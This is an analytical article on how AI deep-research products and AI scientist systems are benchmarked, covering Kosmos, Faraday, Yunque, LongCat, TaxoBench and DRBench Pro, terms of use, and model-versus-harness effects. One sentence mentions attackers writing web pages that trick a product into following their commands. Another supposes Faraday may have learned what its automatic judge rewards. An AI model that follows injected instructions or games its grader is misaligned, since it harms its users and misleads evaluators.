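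The result varied by type of statement. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

- Data analysis: 47 of 55 accurate (85.5%).
- Literature: 23 of 28 accurate (82.1%).
- Synthesis, which interprets the data and the literature together: 11 of 19 accurate (57.9%).

Synthesis, where a scientist would hope to find new ideas, was the least reliable part. The sample was only 19 statements from three reports, so the true rate could be quite different, but it still makes sense to check these claims first.

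Kosmos's 82.1% accuracy on literature statements is not comparable to a deep-research product's citation accuracy. The experts who evaluated the statements looked for support anywhere in the literature, so a true statement with a bad citation could pass. The paper gives no accuracy figure for any other system.

The claim that a Kosmos run does six months of work is weaker evidence of quality. It is based on seven estimates from collaborating research groups, who judged how long they would have needed to reach the same findings. The estimates averaged 6.14 months. A separate calculation allowed 15 minutes for each paper read and two hours for each data analysis, and gave 4.1 months. By that calculation, any system that opened 1,500 papers would count as having done more than two months of work, even if it learned nothing from them.

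Some of the individual findings are better evidence. Scientists had measured brain chemicals in mice that were cooled to protect their brains from injury, and they gave Kosmos the data before their study was public. Kosmos identified the same main process as the scientists, the recycling of the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and nine of its top 15 chemicals matched theirs. This is a good way to test discovery because the result is known but Kosmos couldn't have found it by searching the web. However, this is one of seven discoveries that the Kosmos team chose to present, so it doesn't show how often Kosmos succeeds.

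### Qiushi Engine and ResearchClawBench

In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that Qiushi Engine had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Code on a test of autonomous research. *Chinese AI agent outperforms Anthropic's Claude Code in autonomous research* (Bela, 2026) lists Qiushi Engine, Open Science Desktop and Claude Code, in that order, on the leaderboard. Claude Code is a general coding agent, so the result does not show that Qiushi Engine beat Anthropic's deep-research product.

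*ResearchClawBench* (2026), a test from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 40 tasks in ten sciences, each based on a published paper that the system does not receive. The system gets a question, related papers and raw data, and has to analyze the data and write a report. GPT-5.1 scores the report against an expert rubric. A score of 50 means the report's evidence is as good as the original paper's, and a higher score means it is better.

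One task is to estimate how accurately a quantum computer ran a set of random circuits. OpenClaw had the best score of the agents tested, but it was only 27.45. It earned almost full marks for finding the main trend, that accuracy falls as circuits get deeper. It lost most of the other marks because it left out further checks and a model of the machine's errors. A literature summary would not have been enough either, because the task requires calculations from the supplied measurements.

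Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest score of the agents in the original paper, at 21.5. In July, Qiushi Engine was the only system above 30, according to *Chinese AI*, a summary from the Mexican university UDLAP. It used GPT-5.5, but the newer model alone doesn't seem to explain the lead, since GPT-5.5 had scored no more than 17.0 in the benchmark's own simple harness. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes how Qiushi Engine adds supporting agents for retrieval, exploration and independent checks, but how much each of these helped can't be determined from a leaderboard score.

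A score just above 30 is clearly ahead of the other systems but well short of matching the human papers. The benchmark uses only existing data and involves no physical experiments, so it leaves out the work the team designed Qiushi Engine to do. A system might also lose marks for using a sound method that differs from the original paper's. The benchmark's designers wanted to leave room for new discoveries, but their error analysis classes a different experimental procedure as a failure.

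The benchmark shows why presentation scores are a bad way to compare report writers with AI scientist systems. All seven agents scored above 70 for professionalism, but none scored above 22 on the scientific rubric, and the two scores were only weakly related. Producing a polished report is evidently much easier than doing the analysis it is supposed to describe.

### Faraday and replication

Faraday comes from Inherent, a London company founded by former Google DeepMind staff. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating research. Those two models ran in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex at extra-high reasoning effort.

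The test has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each, the system must reproduce a figure without seeing the original, within a limit on time and computing. The question and the method come from the paper, so the task is more specific than "research" might suggest. But papers often leave out details, so the system has to work out some of the experiment itself.

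The result attracted attention because Faraday's model has only 27 billion parameters. Hughes (2026) explains that Faraday uses coding agents as tools, so that figure covers the model that directs the work but may not include the models that write the code. A comparison of size or cost would have to include all of them.

Inherent also trained Faraday on tasks of this kind, using scores from an automatic judge as the reward, while the rivals were general-purpose models. Faraday led on a separate set of scientific papers that it had not trained on, so its lead is unlikely to come just from memorising the training tasks. It could still have learned what this type of judge rewards. Hughes reports that the judge agrees with human assessments of replication quality, which reduces this concern, but having people score the final outputs of all three systems would be a more direct check.

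Hughes put less weight on the win than the headlines did. He told TechCrunch that the most interesting part was how the company had built the system, according to 凤凰网's *小模型赢了GPT-5.5！这家初创公司有点东西* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Inherent eventually wants to build a system that makes new discoveries, and it regards replication as training for that, as it is for doctoral students.

### What a direct comparison would involve

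None of these comparisons includes a deep-research product. The systems were compared with other AI scientist systems, coding agents, base models or human papers, so a win doesn't show that a system beats deep-research products.

The Kosmos method could be adapted to compare the two kinds of system directly. A tester could give both the same question and dataset, since some products, including OpenAI's, accept files. Experts would then check a random sample of statements from each report without knowing which system had written it. The results should be reported separately for literature, data analysis and synthesis. If the product matched the AI scientist system on literature but produced hardly any data analysis, an overall percentage would hide the main difference between them.

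A report full of textbook facts could score 100% for accuracy, so the experts would also need to say which of the accurate statements were new to them and worth knowing. A product that made 40 correct but familiar statements might be the better choice for a student. A laboratory might prefer a system that made 30 correct statements and 10 wrong ones, if three of the correct ones were new and the laboratory had time to identify them.

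## Why are closed products hard to test fairly?

A tester can only send a commercial product a question and wait for the report. The vendor controls nearly everything in between and can change it at any time, so two people who test "ChatGPT Deep Research" six months apart may be testing rather different systems. By contrast, a tester can download an open system, lock its settings and run the same version again next month.

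### What an outside tester can't see or fix

Some products let the customer pick a base model, but one model name may cover several versions, and the product may pass parts of the work to other models. Vendors also write hidden instructions, often called a system prompt, which the model receives with the customer's question. These might cover how to plan the search or how long the report should be. If a vendor changed one line to ask for shorter reports, the product could lose points on a rubric that rewards coverage, even though the model was the same.

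The search engine is usually hidden too. Microsoft is an exception. Kalelioğlu reports that it tells developers that the Deep Research tool in its Azure cloud service sends queries to Bing. Customers of other products often don't know which search engine the product uses or which sites it leaves out.

Testers know much less about a commercial product's budget than about their own system's. In one of Meituan's experiments, its own system, LongCat, could make up to 600 calls to its model, 500 searches and 500 page reads per task, and write about a million tokens. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* names the model Meituan selected for each of three commercial products, and the reasoning effort for two of them. Otherwise, each product used its own tools and budget. A vendor could reduce that budget at busy times, and a tester would have little way of knowing.

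The systems compared with closed products can also have hidden parts. LongCat searches the web through Meituan's internal services, so an outsider couldn't fully reproduce its side of the comparison.

### The app and the developer interface

Most customers use a deep-research product through an app or website, but vendors may also offer a developer interface (an API), which lets a program send questions and collect reports. Google's two developer versions have dated names, such as "deep-research-preview-04-2026", so two testers can at least check that they asked for the same version. But a result from the developer interface may not apply to the app, which may have different instructions, limits and steps.

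Clarifying questions make it hard to test products fairly. Suppose a product asked to compare heat pumps for a family house asks which country the house is in. Answering "Sweden" gives it information that its rivals lack, while answering "no preference" withholds information its designers expected it to have. Meituan's protocol gives every system only the original task prompt, which treats them equally but gives no credit to a product that is good at finding out what the customer wants.

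Apps may also adapt to the user's earlier conversations, saved instructions or location. A tester can reduce this by using a new account with memory switched off. Location is harder to control for, because features and search results can differ between countries. Anthropic's Research, for example, was available in only three countries at launch.

Usage quotas can slow a test and mix results from different models. In mid-2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber had 25 deep-research runs a month, 10 on the full version and 15 on a "lightweight" version built on the smaller model o4-mini. Running the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench on the full version would have taken one Plus account ten months. ChatGPT switched to the lightweight version automatically when the full version's allowance ran out, so a tester who overlooked the switch could have published a single score for reports from two different models.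 Allowances now vary by plan, and ChatGPT shows how many runs are left.

### What the terms of use allow

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit individual users from attempting to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Users also may not bypass rate limits, try to discover the underlying models or systems, or use the output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same prohibitions. Neither document has a clause against benchmarking or publishing the results, though some database companies' licences do.

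So a person can apparently type in the questions by hand, save the reports and publish the scores, but a script that did the same in the app would break the rule on automatic extraction. Scoring OpenAI's reports does not obviously count as developing a competing model, but training a rival model on them would.

The rules are different for companies and developers. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement prohibits extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services", which leaves room for normal use of the developer interface, and its list of restrictions does not mention benchmarking. But another clause bars each party from putting the other's name on its website or marketing materials without written permission. Read literally, this could apply to a challenger's chart that names OpenAI, though the clause seems meant for companies that advertise a partnership. OpenAI's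 *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, require customers to use the developer interface as its documentation describes. They also state that OpenAI offers beta services "to allow testing and evaluation".

Anthropic prohibits consumers from using its services "through automated or non-human means" unless they have an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. It also forbids scraping data except where its consumer terms allow it. The terms were still dated 8 October 2025 when ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, saved them on 21 October 2026.

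Perplexity's consumer terms also prohibit automated access and data harvesting, according to ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy and Prohibited Conduct*. A machine-written summary on ConductAtlas adds that Perplexity can suspend an application built on its developer interface that competes with Perplexity's products. That could affect a challenger, but such a summary is weak evidence of what a contract says.

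Because of these rules, testers tend to run large tests through the developer interface, while claims of superiority are usually about the app version of the product. Testing apps by hand is slow. The three public benchmarks that Meituan used contain 333 tasks, so a complete test of three products would mean collecting 999 reports. Spreading the work over extra accounts could count as getting round OpenAI's limits.

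### One name, several systems

ChatGPT's deep research started on o3 and moved to GPT-5.2 in February 2026. By September, Meituan had tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Meituan published its results next to older entries from the benchmarks' official leaderboards, so readers can compare versions of the same product. GPT-5.5 was the judge for every score in this table.

| Product and benchmark | Older leaderboard entry | Meituan's 2026 test | Difference |
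|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DeepResearch Bench | 47.84 | 54.95 | +7.11 |
| OpenAI, DeepResearch Bench II | 43.00 | 47.16 | +4.16 |
| Google, DeepResearch Bench | 49.98 | 50.21 | +0.23 |
| Google, DeepResearch Bench II | 41.40 | 46.72 | +5.32 |

OpenAI's older and newer products score 7.11 points apart on DeepResearch Bench, a large difference on that scale. If the reference reports averaged 7.5 out of 10, the older product averaged about 6.9 and the newer one about 9.1. How strong a competing system looks can therefore depend on which version it is compared with. For example, LongCat's score of 55.25 is 7.4 points above the older OpenAI entry but only 0.3 above the newer one.

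The difference cannot all be credited to the new model. Meituan notes that the products' tools and budgets differed from those behind the leaderboard entries, and the number of reports it scored varied between systems. The web had also changed since the older product ran. The dates of the products' runs are uncertain because the leaderboard lists the older entry only as "openai-deepresearch", and Meituan dates only LongCat's own run, to 14 September.

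The effect of a version change also depends on the test. Google's product hardly improved on DeepResearch Bench but gained more than five points on DeepResearch Bench II. Meituan had selected Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models, whereas the older entries used Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first benchmark and Gemini 3 Pro on the second. Selecting a different model might have produced a higher score. On DeepResearch Bench II, the judge read only the text of the older reports, not their embedded images, which could explain part of the gain.

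A new judge can rescore stored reports, which is how the older entries got scores from GPT-5.5. But nobody can run the 2025 product on today's web, or separate the effect of the model from the other changes afterwards. OpenAI says in its European terms that it may not keep its services "in their current form for any particular period of time".

### Seven products in TaxoBench

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products through their own interfaces. The benchmark uses 72 published surveys of research on language models. Given a survey's topic, each product had to find the important papers and arrange them in a tree of subtopics. The team then counted how many of the survey's cited papers the product had found.

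OpenAI's product, then built on o3, had the highest recall, finding 20.92% of those papers. Gemini found 15.23%, Grok 12.82% and Perplexity 6.61%. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each found less than 5%. When the team ran the test three times, OpenAI's product averaged 17.76%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

The team ran all seven products in November and December 2025 and published the prompts word for word. This lets readers see that the products did not all get the same instructions:

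- DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao could list only papers available on the preprint server arXiv, so they had no chance of finding the others. These were the three products with the lowest recall. Most language-model research is on arXiv, though, so the restriction probably explains only a small part of their low scores.
- Gemini's prompt described the field as "LLM alignment" for every survey, whatever its real topic, because of an error in the template. Gemini still came second. With a correct prompt it might have come closer to OpenAI's product, so the gap between the two is uncertain.

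Zhang and colleagues deserve credit for reporting these faults. If they had said only that all seven products received "the same task", their comparison would have looked more rigorous, but readers would not have learned about the faults.

The missing trajectories limited what the team could check. A product that found the original survey could copy its list of references, so the team searched the 504 outputs for the survey's own title and found it in 119. Removing those titles did not change recall, because a survey does not cite itself. This check can't rule out copying, because a product could have opened the survey, taken papers from its reference list and left the survey out of its answer. Qwen listed the survey 77 times and still had a recall of only 4.35%, so it evidently copied little. For the other products, only a record of the pages they opened could show whether they copied.

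### Old models as a control

Zhang and colleagues also tested two generations of base models to see whether their findings would hold when the model changed. These models received the experts' papers and only had to organise them, so this control does not cover the seven products. The best score for matching the experts' groupings rose from 31.24% to 34.92%, on a scale where random grouping scores about zero. In all 70 runs across both generations, the trees averaged between 2.99 and 3.97 levels, compared with 4.86 in the experts' trees, so their shallowness is less likely to be a quirk of one version.

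The control also showed that a developer interface can accept a setting and ignore it. The team ran Gemini 3 Pro with its "thinking" setting on and off, and the outputs were identical for all 72 surveys. For the newer models, the team therefore recorded the number of reasoning tokens returned as well as the setting it sent. Claude Sonnet 5 returned no reasoning tokens under either setting, so the team couldn't confirm that the two runs differed. The same setting also produced different amounts of reasoning across models. At "high" effort, Grok 4 used 924 reasoning tokens and Qwen3.8-Max used 12,797.

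In 2026 the team repeated the search test with three newer models. This time it used developer interfaces with web search instead of the products. Two of the models come from companies whose products were in the original test:

| System | Access | Papers listed per topic | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | App, 2025 | 35.4 | 20.92% | 29.29% | 24.41% |
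| GPT-5.6 Sol | API, 2026 | 94.4 | 23.75% | 13.73% | 17.40% |
| Qwen Deep Research | App, 2025 | 42.8 | 4.35% | 7.83% | 5.59% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | API, 2026 | 171.0 | 25.14% | 8.00% | 12.14% |

OpenAI's F1 score was lower in the retest, although its newer product scored much higher than the old one on DeepResearch Bench. The retest can't show whether the product improved, because it used GPT-5.6 Sol with a search tool, which is not the same system as ChatGPT's deep research with GPT-5.6 Sol selected. The new prompt also replaced the survey's title with a neutral description of the topic and included an instruction not to copy existing surveys. The retest is still useful evidence about newer models with search.

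### Keeping a usable record

Testers can't freeze a product, but they can record how they tested it. Kalelioğlu fixed the prompts, model settings and scoring rules before the main runs and did not repeat any task to improve a low score. This prevents a tester from trying several settings and publishing only the one that scored best. Such settings are easier to fix in command-line tools and developer interfaces, which were all Kalelioğlu's test used. But the test did not record how many searches Gemini CLI was billed for, so part of that tool's cost is unknown.

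For a product in an app, a useful entry for one run might read: "12 November 2026, 14:05 UTC; ChatGPT deep research, Pro plan, United Kingdom; GPT-5.6 Sol selected; memory off; one clarifying question, answered 'no preference'; 31 minutes; full report and activity history saved." This invented entry would let a later tester see which conditions had changed, although it would not show the hidden instructions or the search engine. Repeating a few tasks at the start and end of the test could also reveal an update made in between, if its effect was larger than the normal variation between runs.

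Saved reports matter most because others can rescore them with a better judge. Zhang and colleagues kept the products' raw outputs in a private archive, explaining that the outputs contain proprietary material and provider-specific information. This is cautious, at least for OpenAI, whose terms give users ownership of their output. The other vendors' terms may be stricter. Without the reports, outsiders can rerun the scoring program but can't check the products' published scores.

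### The vendors' side

Vendors can reasonably object that a fair test need not examine the parts of their product separately. Customers buy the whole product, so testing it as delivered measures what they will use. Forcing every system to use the same search engine could penalise a vendor for having built a good one. Frequent updates are also mostly good for customers, even though they make old scores harder to use.

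Companies also have sensible reasons for secrecy. A full trajectory shows competitors how a product plans and searches, and they could train their own models on it. Meituan itself trains LongCat's models on recorded research runs, so such records have commercial value. Publishing the hidden instructions could also help an attacker write a web page that tricks the product into following the attacker's commands.

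These reasons are much weaker for basic facts about a run. A vendor could label each report with the product version, date, number of searches and time taken without revealing how the system works. Google already publishes typical search and token counts for its developer versions and puts dates in their names. If vendors also kept each dated version available for a few months, testers could repeat a comparison before the product changed.

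## Does a win come from the model, the harness, the search engine or the budget?

When one research system outscores another, the two usually differ in base model, harness, search engine and budget, so readers can't tell from the scores which difference mattered. Suppose a team puts this year's best model into a new harness and beats a product that runs on last year's model. The harness might account for most of the lead or none of it. Other developers need to know which, because they can copy a harness. Buyers also need to know, because a lead that comes from a newer model may vanish when the vendor upgrades its product's model.

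Outsiders can't change one part of a commercial product while keeping the rest the same. Some developers have done this with their own systems and published enough results to estimate, at least roughly, how much each part contributed to a win.

### Yunque's lead over OpenAI

Yunque DeepResearch, Tencent's open-source system from January 2026, runs on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Cai and colleagues compare its scores on four tests with those of OpenAI's deep-research product. They also list scores for Gemini 3 Pro with basic tools in a simple ReAct harness, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls. This is the closest the comparison comes to testing the base model alone. It lets us divide Yunque's lead over OpenAI's product into the lead Gemini 3 Pro already has in the simple harness and what the rest of Yunque's system adds.

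| Test | OpenAI's product | Gemini 3 Pro, simple harness | Yunque | Lead before Yunque's harness | Added by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 26.6 | 45.8 | 51.7 | 19.2 | 5.9 |
| BrowseComp | 51.5 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 42.9 | 67.1 | 75.9 | 24.2 | 8.8 |
| GAIA | 67.4 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Yunque scored 25.1 points higher than OpenAI's product, almost twice its score, but the base model alone was already 19.2 points ahead and Tencent's harness added the other 5.9. On BrowseComp, the base model was only one point ahead of OpenAI's product and the harness added ten. This difference makes sense because BrowseComp depends more on long searches, which a harness can organise.

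The harness also helped other base models. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.8 points on GAIA and 8.1 on BrowseComp. It raised Kimi K2 Thinking's score by 4.9 points on GAIA but did not improve it on BrowseComp-ZH. These results are better evidence for the design than the lead over OpenAI. They also show how much the model matters, since Yunque running on DeepSeek scored 46.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro without the harness.

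### Scores copied from announcements

Cai and colleagues use an asterisk to mark every score they took from an official report instead of measuring it themselves, including all of the OpenAI product's scores. The product's scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam match those in OpenAI's launch announcement of February 2025, so these tests compare Yunque with the product as it was eleven months earlier. The copied score for Google's product on Humanity's Last Exam is 26.9, nearly 19 points below the score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so it presumably comes from an older version too.

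Tencent ran Gemini 3 Pro on three of the four tests and took only the Humanity's Last Exam score, 45.8, from Google. The ten-point gain on BrowseComp is therefore the difference between two runs by the same team in the same month. The 5.9-point gain on the exam is the difference between Tencent's run and Google's figure, which may differ in tools, settings, grading or questions. Tencent used only the exam's 2,158 text-only questions, whereas OpenAI's 26.6 dates from when the exam had more than 3,000. The division of the total gain into 19.2 and 5.9 points is therefore approximate. The 19.2 points between OpenAI's score and Gemini's also include any effect of search tools and budget, so they don't measure the model's contribution alone.

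Copying scores costs nothing, and a vendor probably ran its own product competently, whereas a challenger might set up a rival's badly. But readers who see an old score next to a new system may assume that both are current. *O-Researcher* (2026), a paper by the AI Agent Team of the phone maker OPPO, gives the products of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity exactly the DeepResearch Bench scores that Du and colleagues measured in April 2025, nine months before the paper appeared. Its table doesn't mark the scores as copied.

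A developer's own baseline can also vary within the same paper. The OPPO team reports that splitting each question into parallel subtasks raised GPT-5's score on DeepResearch Bench from 42.92 to 49.60, a gain of 6.7 points. But the paper's main table gives GPT-5 a score of 46.77 on the same benchmark, which would reduce the gain to 2.8 points.

### Removing one part at a time

Another way to study a harness is to remove its parts one by one. Yunque has a memory module that condenses finished subtasks into short summaries, and a supervisor that looks for signs that the agent is stuck. When it finds them, the supervisor deletes the failed steps from the record and makes the agent try again.

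Removing the memory module lowered Yunque's BrowseComp score from 62.5 to 52.1, about what Gemini 3 Pro had scored in the simple harness. Removing the supervisor instead lowered it by 4.4 points. Together, the two losses exceed the ten points that the harness had added. The parts evidently depend on one another, so the losses don't show how much of the gain each part contributed.

On GAIA, Yunque scored 69.9 without its supervisor, lower than the simple harness's 73.8. One possible explanation is that a complicated harness causes new failures, and part of what the supervisor does is correct them. On Humanity's Last Exam, removing a part never lowered the score by more than 1.2 points, far less than the 5.9 that the harness supposedly added. The remaining parts may make up for the missing one, or the copied 45.8 may be a poor baseline.

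### LongCat's missing combination

Meituan changed the model and the harness of its LongCat system separately. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives results for three configurations:

| Configuration | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model, simple harness | 47.65 | 33.13 | 60.33 | 47.04 |
| Previous model, new harness | 53.58 | 48.68 | 71.90 | 58.05 |
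| New model, new harness | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 | 62.14 |

The new harness raised the previous model's average by 11.0 points, and the new model then added 4.1. The harness accounts for nearly three quarters of the improvement when it is changed first, but its share could differ if the model were changed first. The experiment can't settle this because it tested only three of the four combinations, leaving out the new model in the simple harness.

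If the fourth combination had averaged 51, the new model would be worth about four points in either harness, and the conclusion would hold. If it had averaged 57, the new model alone would have added ten of the 15 points, and the new harness only the other five. An average of 48 would mean that the new model helps very little without the new harness.

Meituan trains its models on recorded runs of the harness, so it is unclear how much the new model still needs the harness. The model may have learned to plan well without it, or it may have learned habits that help only when it runs inside the harness.

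Other results suggest that the fit between model and harness matters. The page *HF Open Deep Research* on HAL, Princeton's leaderboard for AI agents, lists GAIA scores for 15 model configurations in an open-source research harness from Hugging Face. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven months earlier, scored 37.0%. The newer model probably scored lower because the harness suited it badly, not because it was worse at research in general.

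LongCat's gains also vary by benchmark, which its averages don't show. On DeepResearch Bench II, the new harness added 15.6 points and the new model added 2.7. On ResearchRubrics, the harness added 11.6 points and the model added 7.9.

Budget may also account for part of the 11-point gain from the new harness. Both harnesses used the same search and page-reading services and had the same overall limits. But the new one has three planners, several researchers working in parallel and a team of editors, so it probably used much more of what the limits allowed. Meituan warns that the limits "do not imply equal realized compute".

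Meituan came closer to matching budgets in a separate test on development questions, where it replaced the parallel researchers with a single one that had their combined tool allowance. The average score fell by 1.84 points, compared with 4.35 when Meituan simplified the planning stage. Planning may therefore matter more than dividing up the research, but this evidence is only suggestive because Meituan had already inspected the questions during development and the amount of computing still varied between runs.

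### Simple baselines

Before crediting a complicated system, a tester should check how well a simple one does. In mid-2025, FutureSearch (2025), a firm that tests web research tools, ran 11 commercial tools on 66 tasks with known answers. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode with o3 and web search came first, clearly ahead of OpenAI's deep-research product, which took much longer. Perplexity's ordinary Pro mode also beat Perplexity Deep Research. But Gemini Deep Research beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, and Claude's two modes were about equal. Each tool attempted each task only once.

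Tasks with a definite answer may not suit a mode designed to write long reports. But *DRBench Pro*, which scores how much of a subject a report covers, produced a similar result in 2026. With ordinary web search, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.04 and Grok 4.5 scored 50.98. Both beat all three deep-research products tested, the best of which, OpenAI's o3 version, scored 49.45. The search models were newer, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the mode. Perplexity's research product beat the company's ordinary reasoning model with search, 46.06 to 44.76, but cost eleven times as much per report.

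A system that beats a vendor's deep-research product might therefore still lose to that vendor's chat mode, which customers already have. Including the chat mode in a comparison takes little extra work.

FutureSearch also ran the vendors' models in its own simple agent, where o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about equally well. In the vendors' apps, o3 did much better than Claude. o3 did better in ChatGPT than in FutureSearch's agent, while Claude did worse in Anthropic's app, which apparently couldn't read PDF files at the time. Since the two models were roughly equal in the same agent, most of the gap between the apps probably came from the software and tools around the models.

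Testers can also run a cheap model in a free harness. For 24 of its 144 cases, *DRBench Pro* ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in both LangChain's Open Deep Research and the benchmark's own harness, and compared the results.

| System | Coverage | Searches per report | Words per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in Open Deep Research | 57.11 | 134 | 7,130 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in the benchmark's own harness | 45.43 | 10 | 1,437 |
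| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 52.15 | not known | 5,344 |

When Open Deep Research replaced the benchmark's harness, with DeepSeek's model unchanged, the score rose by almost 12 points and overtook OpenAI's product. Open Deep Research also made more than 13 times as many searches, wrote reports five times as long, and searched the live web instead of a stored copy of Wikipedia. Its design may be better, or the model may do better with 134 searches than with ten. Limiting Open Deep Research to ten searches would help separate the two explanations.

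### Holding search fixed

None of these comparisons changes only the search engine. Testers can keep search constant by having every system search a frozen corpus, a stored collection of documents, instead of the live web. They can also swap the search tool while keeping the model and the documents the same.

Several benchmarks work this way:

- BrowseComp-Plus supplies a fixed collection of documents for questions from BrowseComp.
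- DeepResearchGym provides a search service that gives reproducible results, along with its own scoring method.
- FutureSearch collected thousands of web pages for each task, often tens of thousands, and serves them to agents in place of the live pages.

*DRBench Pro* tested seven base models in its own harness. All seven searched the same copy of Wikipedia, dated 1 July 2026, with the same workflow and the same limits. Their scores ranged from 32.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 47.94 for Qwen3.8 Max, so changing only the base model changed the score by up to about 16 points.

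The biggest drawback of a frozen corpus is that hosted products can't be tested on it, because they search the live web with their own tools. FutureSearch had to let the products use the live web while its own agents used stored pages. It also had to leave out tasks that involved blocking a website where someone had published the answer. A frozen corpus is therefore more useful for comparing challengers with each other than for comparing them with products.

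A stored collection may also lack pages that an unusual but sensible query would have found, so it can penalise inventive searching.

The choice of documents can also favour some systems. In *DRBench Pro*, Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.94 in the benchmark's own harness but only 36.53 with the model's built-in web search. The harness searches only Wikipedia, the source of the scoring criteria. Each report cost 44 cents in the harness, against 9 cents with the built-in search. Harness, source and budget could each explain part of the gap.

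Systems compared on a benchmark with a fixed search service may still have used different search tools. *O-Researcher* reports that OPPO's larger model covered 77.3% of the key points on DeepResearchGym, compared with 62.4% for OpenAI's product. The team chose the benchmark's "Commercial" configuration, in which every system uses its own search tools, so the search engine could account for some of this lead.

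There is some evidence that skills practised on stored pages carry over to the live web. Chen and colleagues, who built the small open model DR Tulu 2, compared training with live searches to training with stored pages, testing both on the live web. Accuracy rose from 27.5% before training to 35.4% with live searches and to 38.2% with stored pages. However, they had gathered the stored pages to suit the training questions.

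### Searches, steps and time

A system that searches more has more chances to find what it needs. In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) counted the searches four systems made per task, distinguishing dependent searches, which follow up earlier ones, from independent searches, which open new lines of enquiry. They worked out the smallest set of queries that would find the requested information, and measured how much of it each system covered.

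| System | Dependent searches | Independent searches | Necessary queries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's product | 34 | 64 | 66.0% |
| Perplexity's product | 15 | 25 | 52.0% |
| Gemini's product | 39 | 24 | 46.8% |
| DeepResearcher (open) | 5 | 5 | 53.4% |

OpenAI's product made roughly ten times as many searches as DeepResearcher, so its lead is partly due to a larger budget. Yet DeepResearcher covered slightly more of the necessary queries than Perplexity's and Gemini's products, which made several times as many searches as it did. Java and colleagues found that breadth of search correlates strongly with accuracy, and they conclude that it is the bottleneck. But with so few systems, all built on different models, the correlation can't show that extra searches would have helped any one of them.

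Changing the budget of a single system is more informative. The OPPO team varied the number of steps in OAgents, an open harness, and it scored 48.80 on DeepResearch Bench with 5 steps, 49.61 with 10 and 50.76 with 20. Quadrupling the steps, which requires no new idea, raised the score by about two points. That is a large difference on a benchmark where the leaders can be less than half a point apart.

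Time limits vary as much as search counts. Yunque could run for up to 90 minutes and make up to 75 tool calls on one question, whereas OpenAI's product took 5 to 30 minutes when it launched. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet systematically analysed Yunque's token use or running time. Part of Yunque's lead may therefore come from longer runs.

Models given the same limits use them to different extents. In *DRBench Pro*'s own harness, every model could open pages up to 48 times per report, but Qwen3.8 Max averaged 30 and Gemma 4 31B averaged nine. Deciding when to keep reading is part of a model's ability, so it seems fair to let this difference count. More activity doesn't always lead to a higher score. For a report on the American restaurant chain Horn & Hardart, GLM 5.2 used twice as many tokens as DeepSeek V4 Flash but scored 29.19 to DeepSeek's 45.54, although GLM had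 the better average over the whole benchmark.

### Accuracy against cost

Testers can plot each system's accuracy against its cost to see how much more accurate the more expensive systems are. A system is on the chart's frontier if no other system is at least as accurate for less money.

HAL's results show that price can be a poor predictor of accuracy. In the Hugging Face harness, GPT-5 scored 62.8% on GAIA for $360, while Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% for $1,686. Claude Opus 4.1 on its high setting scored 25.5% for $1,474. The cheapest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 19.4% for $19. According to *HF Open Deep Research*, none of the 15 configurations was on the frontier of accuracy and cost, meaning that for each one, another combination of model and harness on the leaderboard offered a better trade-off between the two. All of these models date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date.

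The model costs in *DRBench Pro* allow the same analysis for newer systems and for three commercial products:

| System | Coverage | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with web search | 57.04 | $1.81 |
| Grok 4.5 with web search | 50.98 | $0.23 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 49.45 | $2.13 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.06 | $0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in the benchmark's own harness | 42.63 | $0.01 |
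| Qwen Deep Research | 35.16 | $0.21 |

None of the three deep-research products was on the frontier. OpenAI's product cost about nine times as much as Grok 4.5 and covered slightly less. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 86% of OpenAI's score for less than 1% of the cost, although it had the advantage of searching Wikipedia. These figures reflect only one measure of quality, so a buyer who cares more about citations or clear writing could reasonably choose differently.

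Chen and colleagues report that DR Tulu 2 achieves the best results among open research agents "at a fraction of the cost". They plot average accuracy on ten benchmarks against API cost per question, on a scale that ends at 25 cents. DR Tulu 2 trails a model nearly 100 times its size by 0.9 points, but someone with thousands of questions to answer may care more about the price than that gap.

Cost per question leaves out the cost of training, which matters to anyone who wants to build a similar system. By using stored pages, the team paid $17.52 in search fees, compared with $4,548 for live searches. Neither figure includes the computing needed to train the model. Stored pages also cut the average wait for searches from 186 seconds per training attempt to 0.8 seconds.

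### Equal budgets or products as sold?

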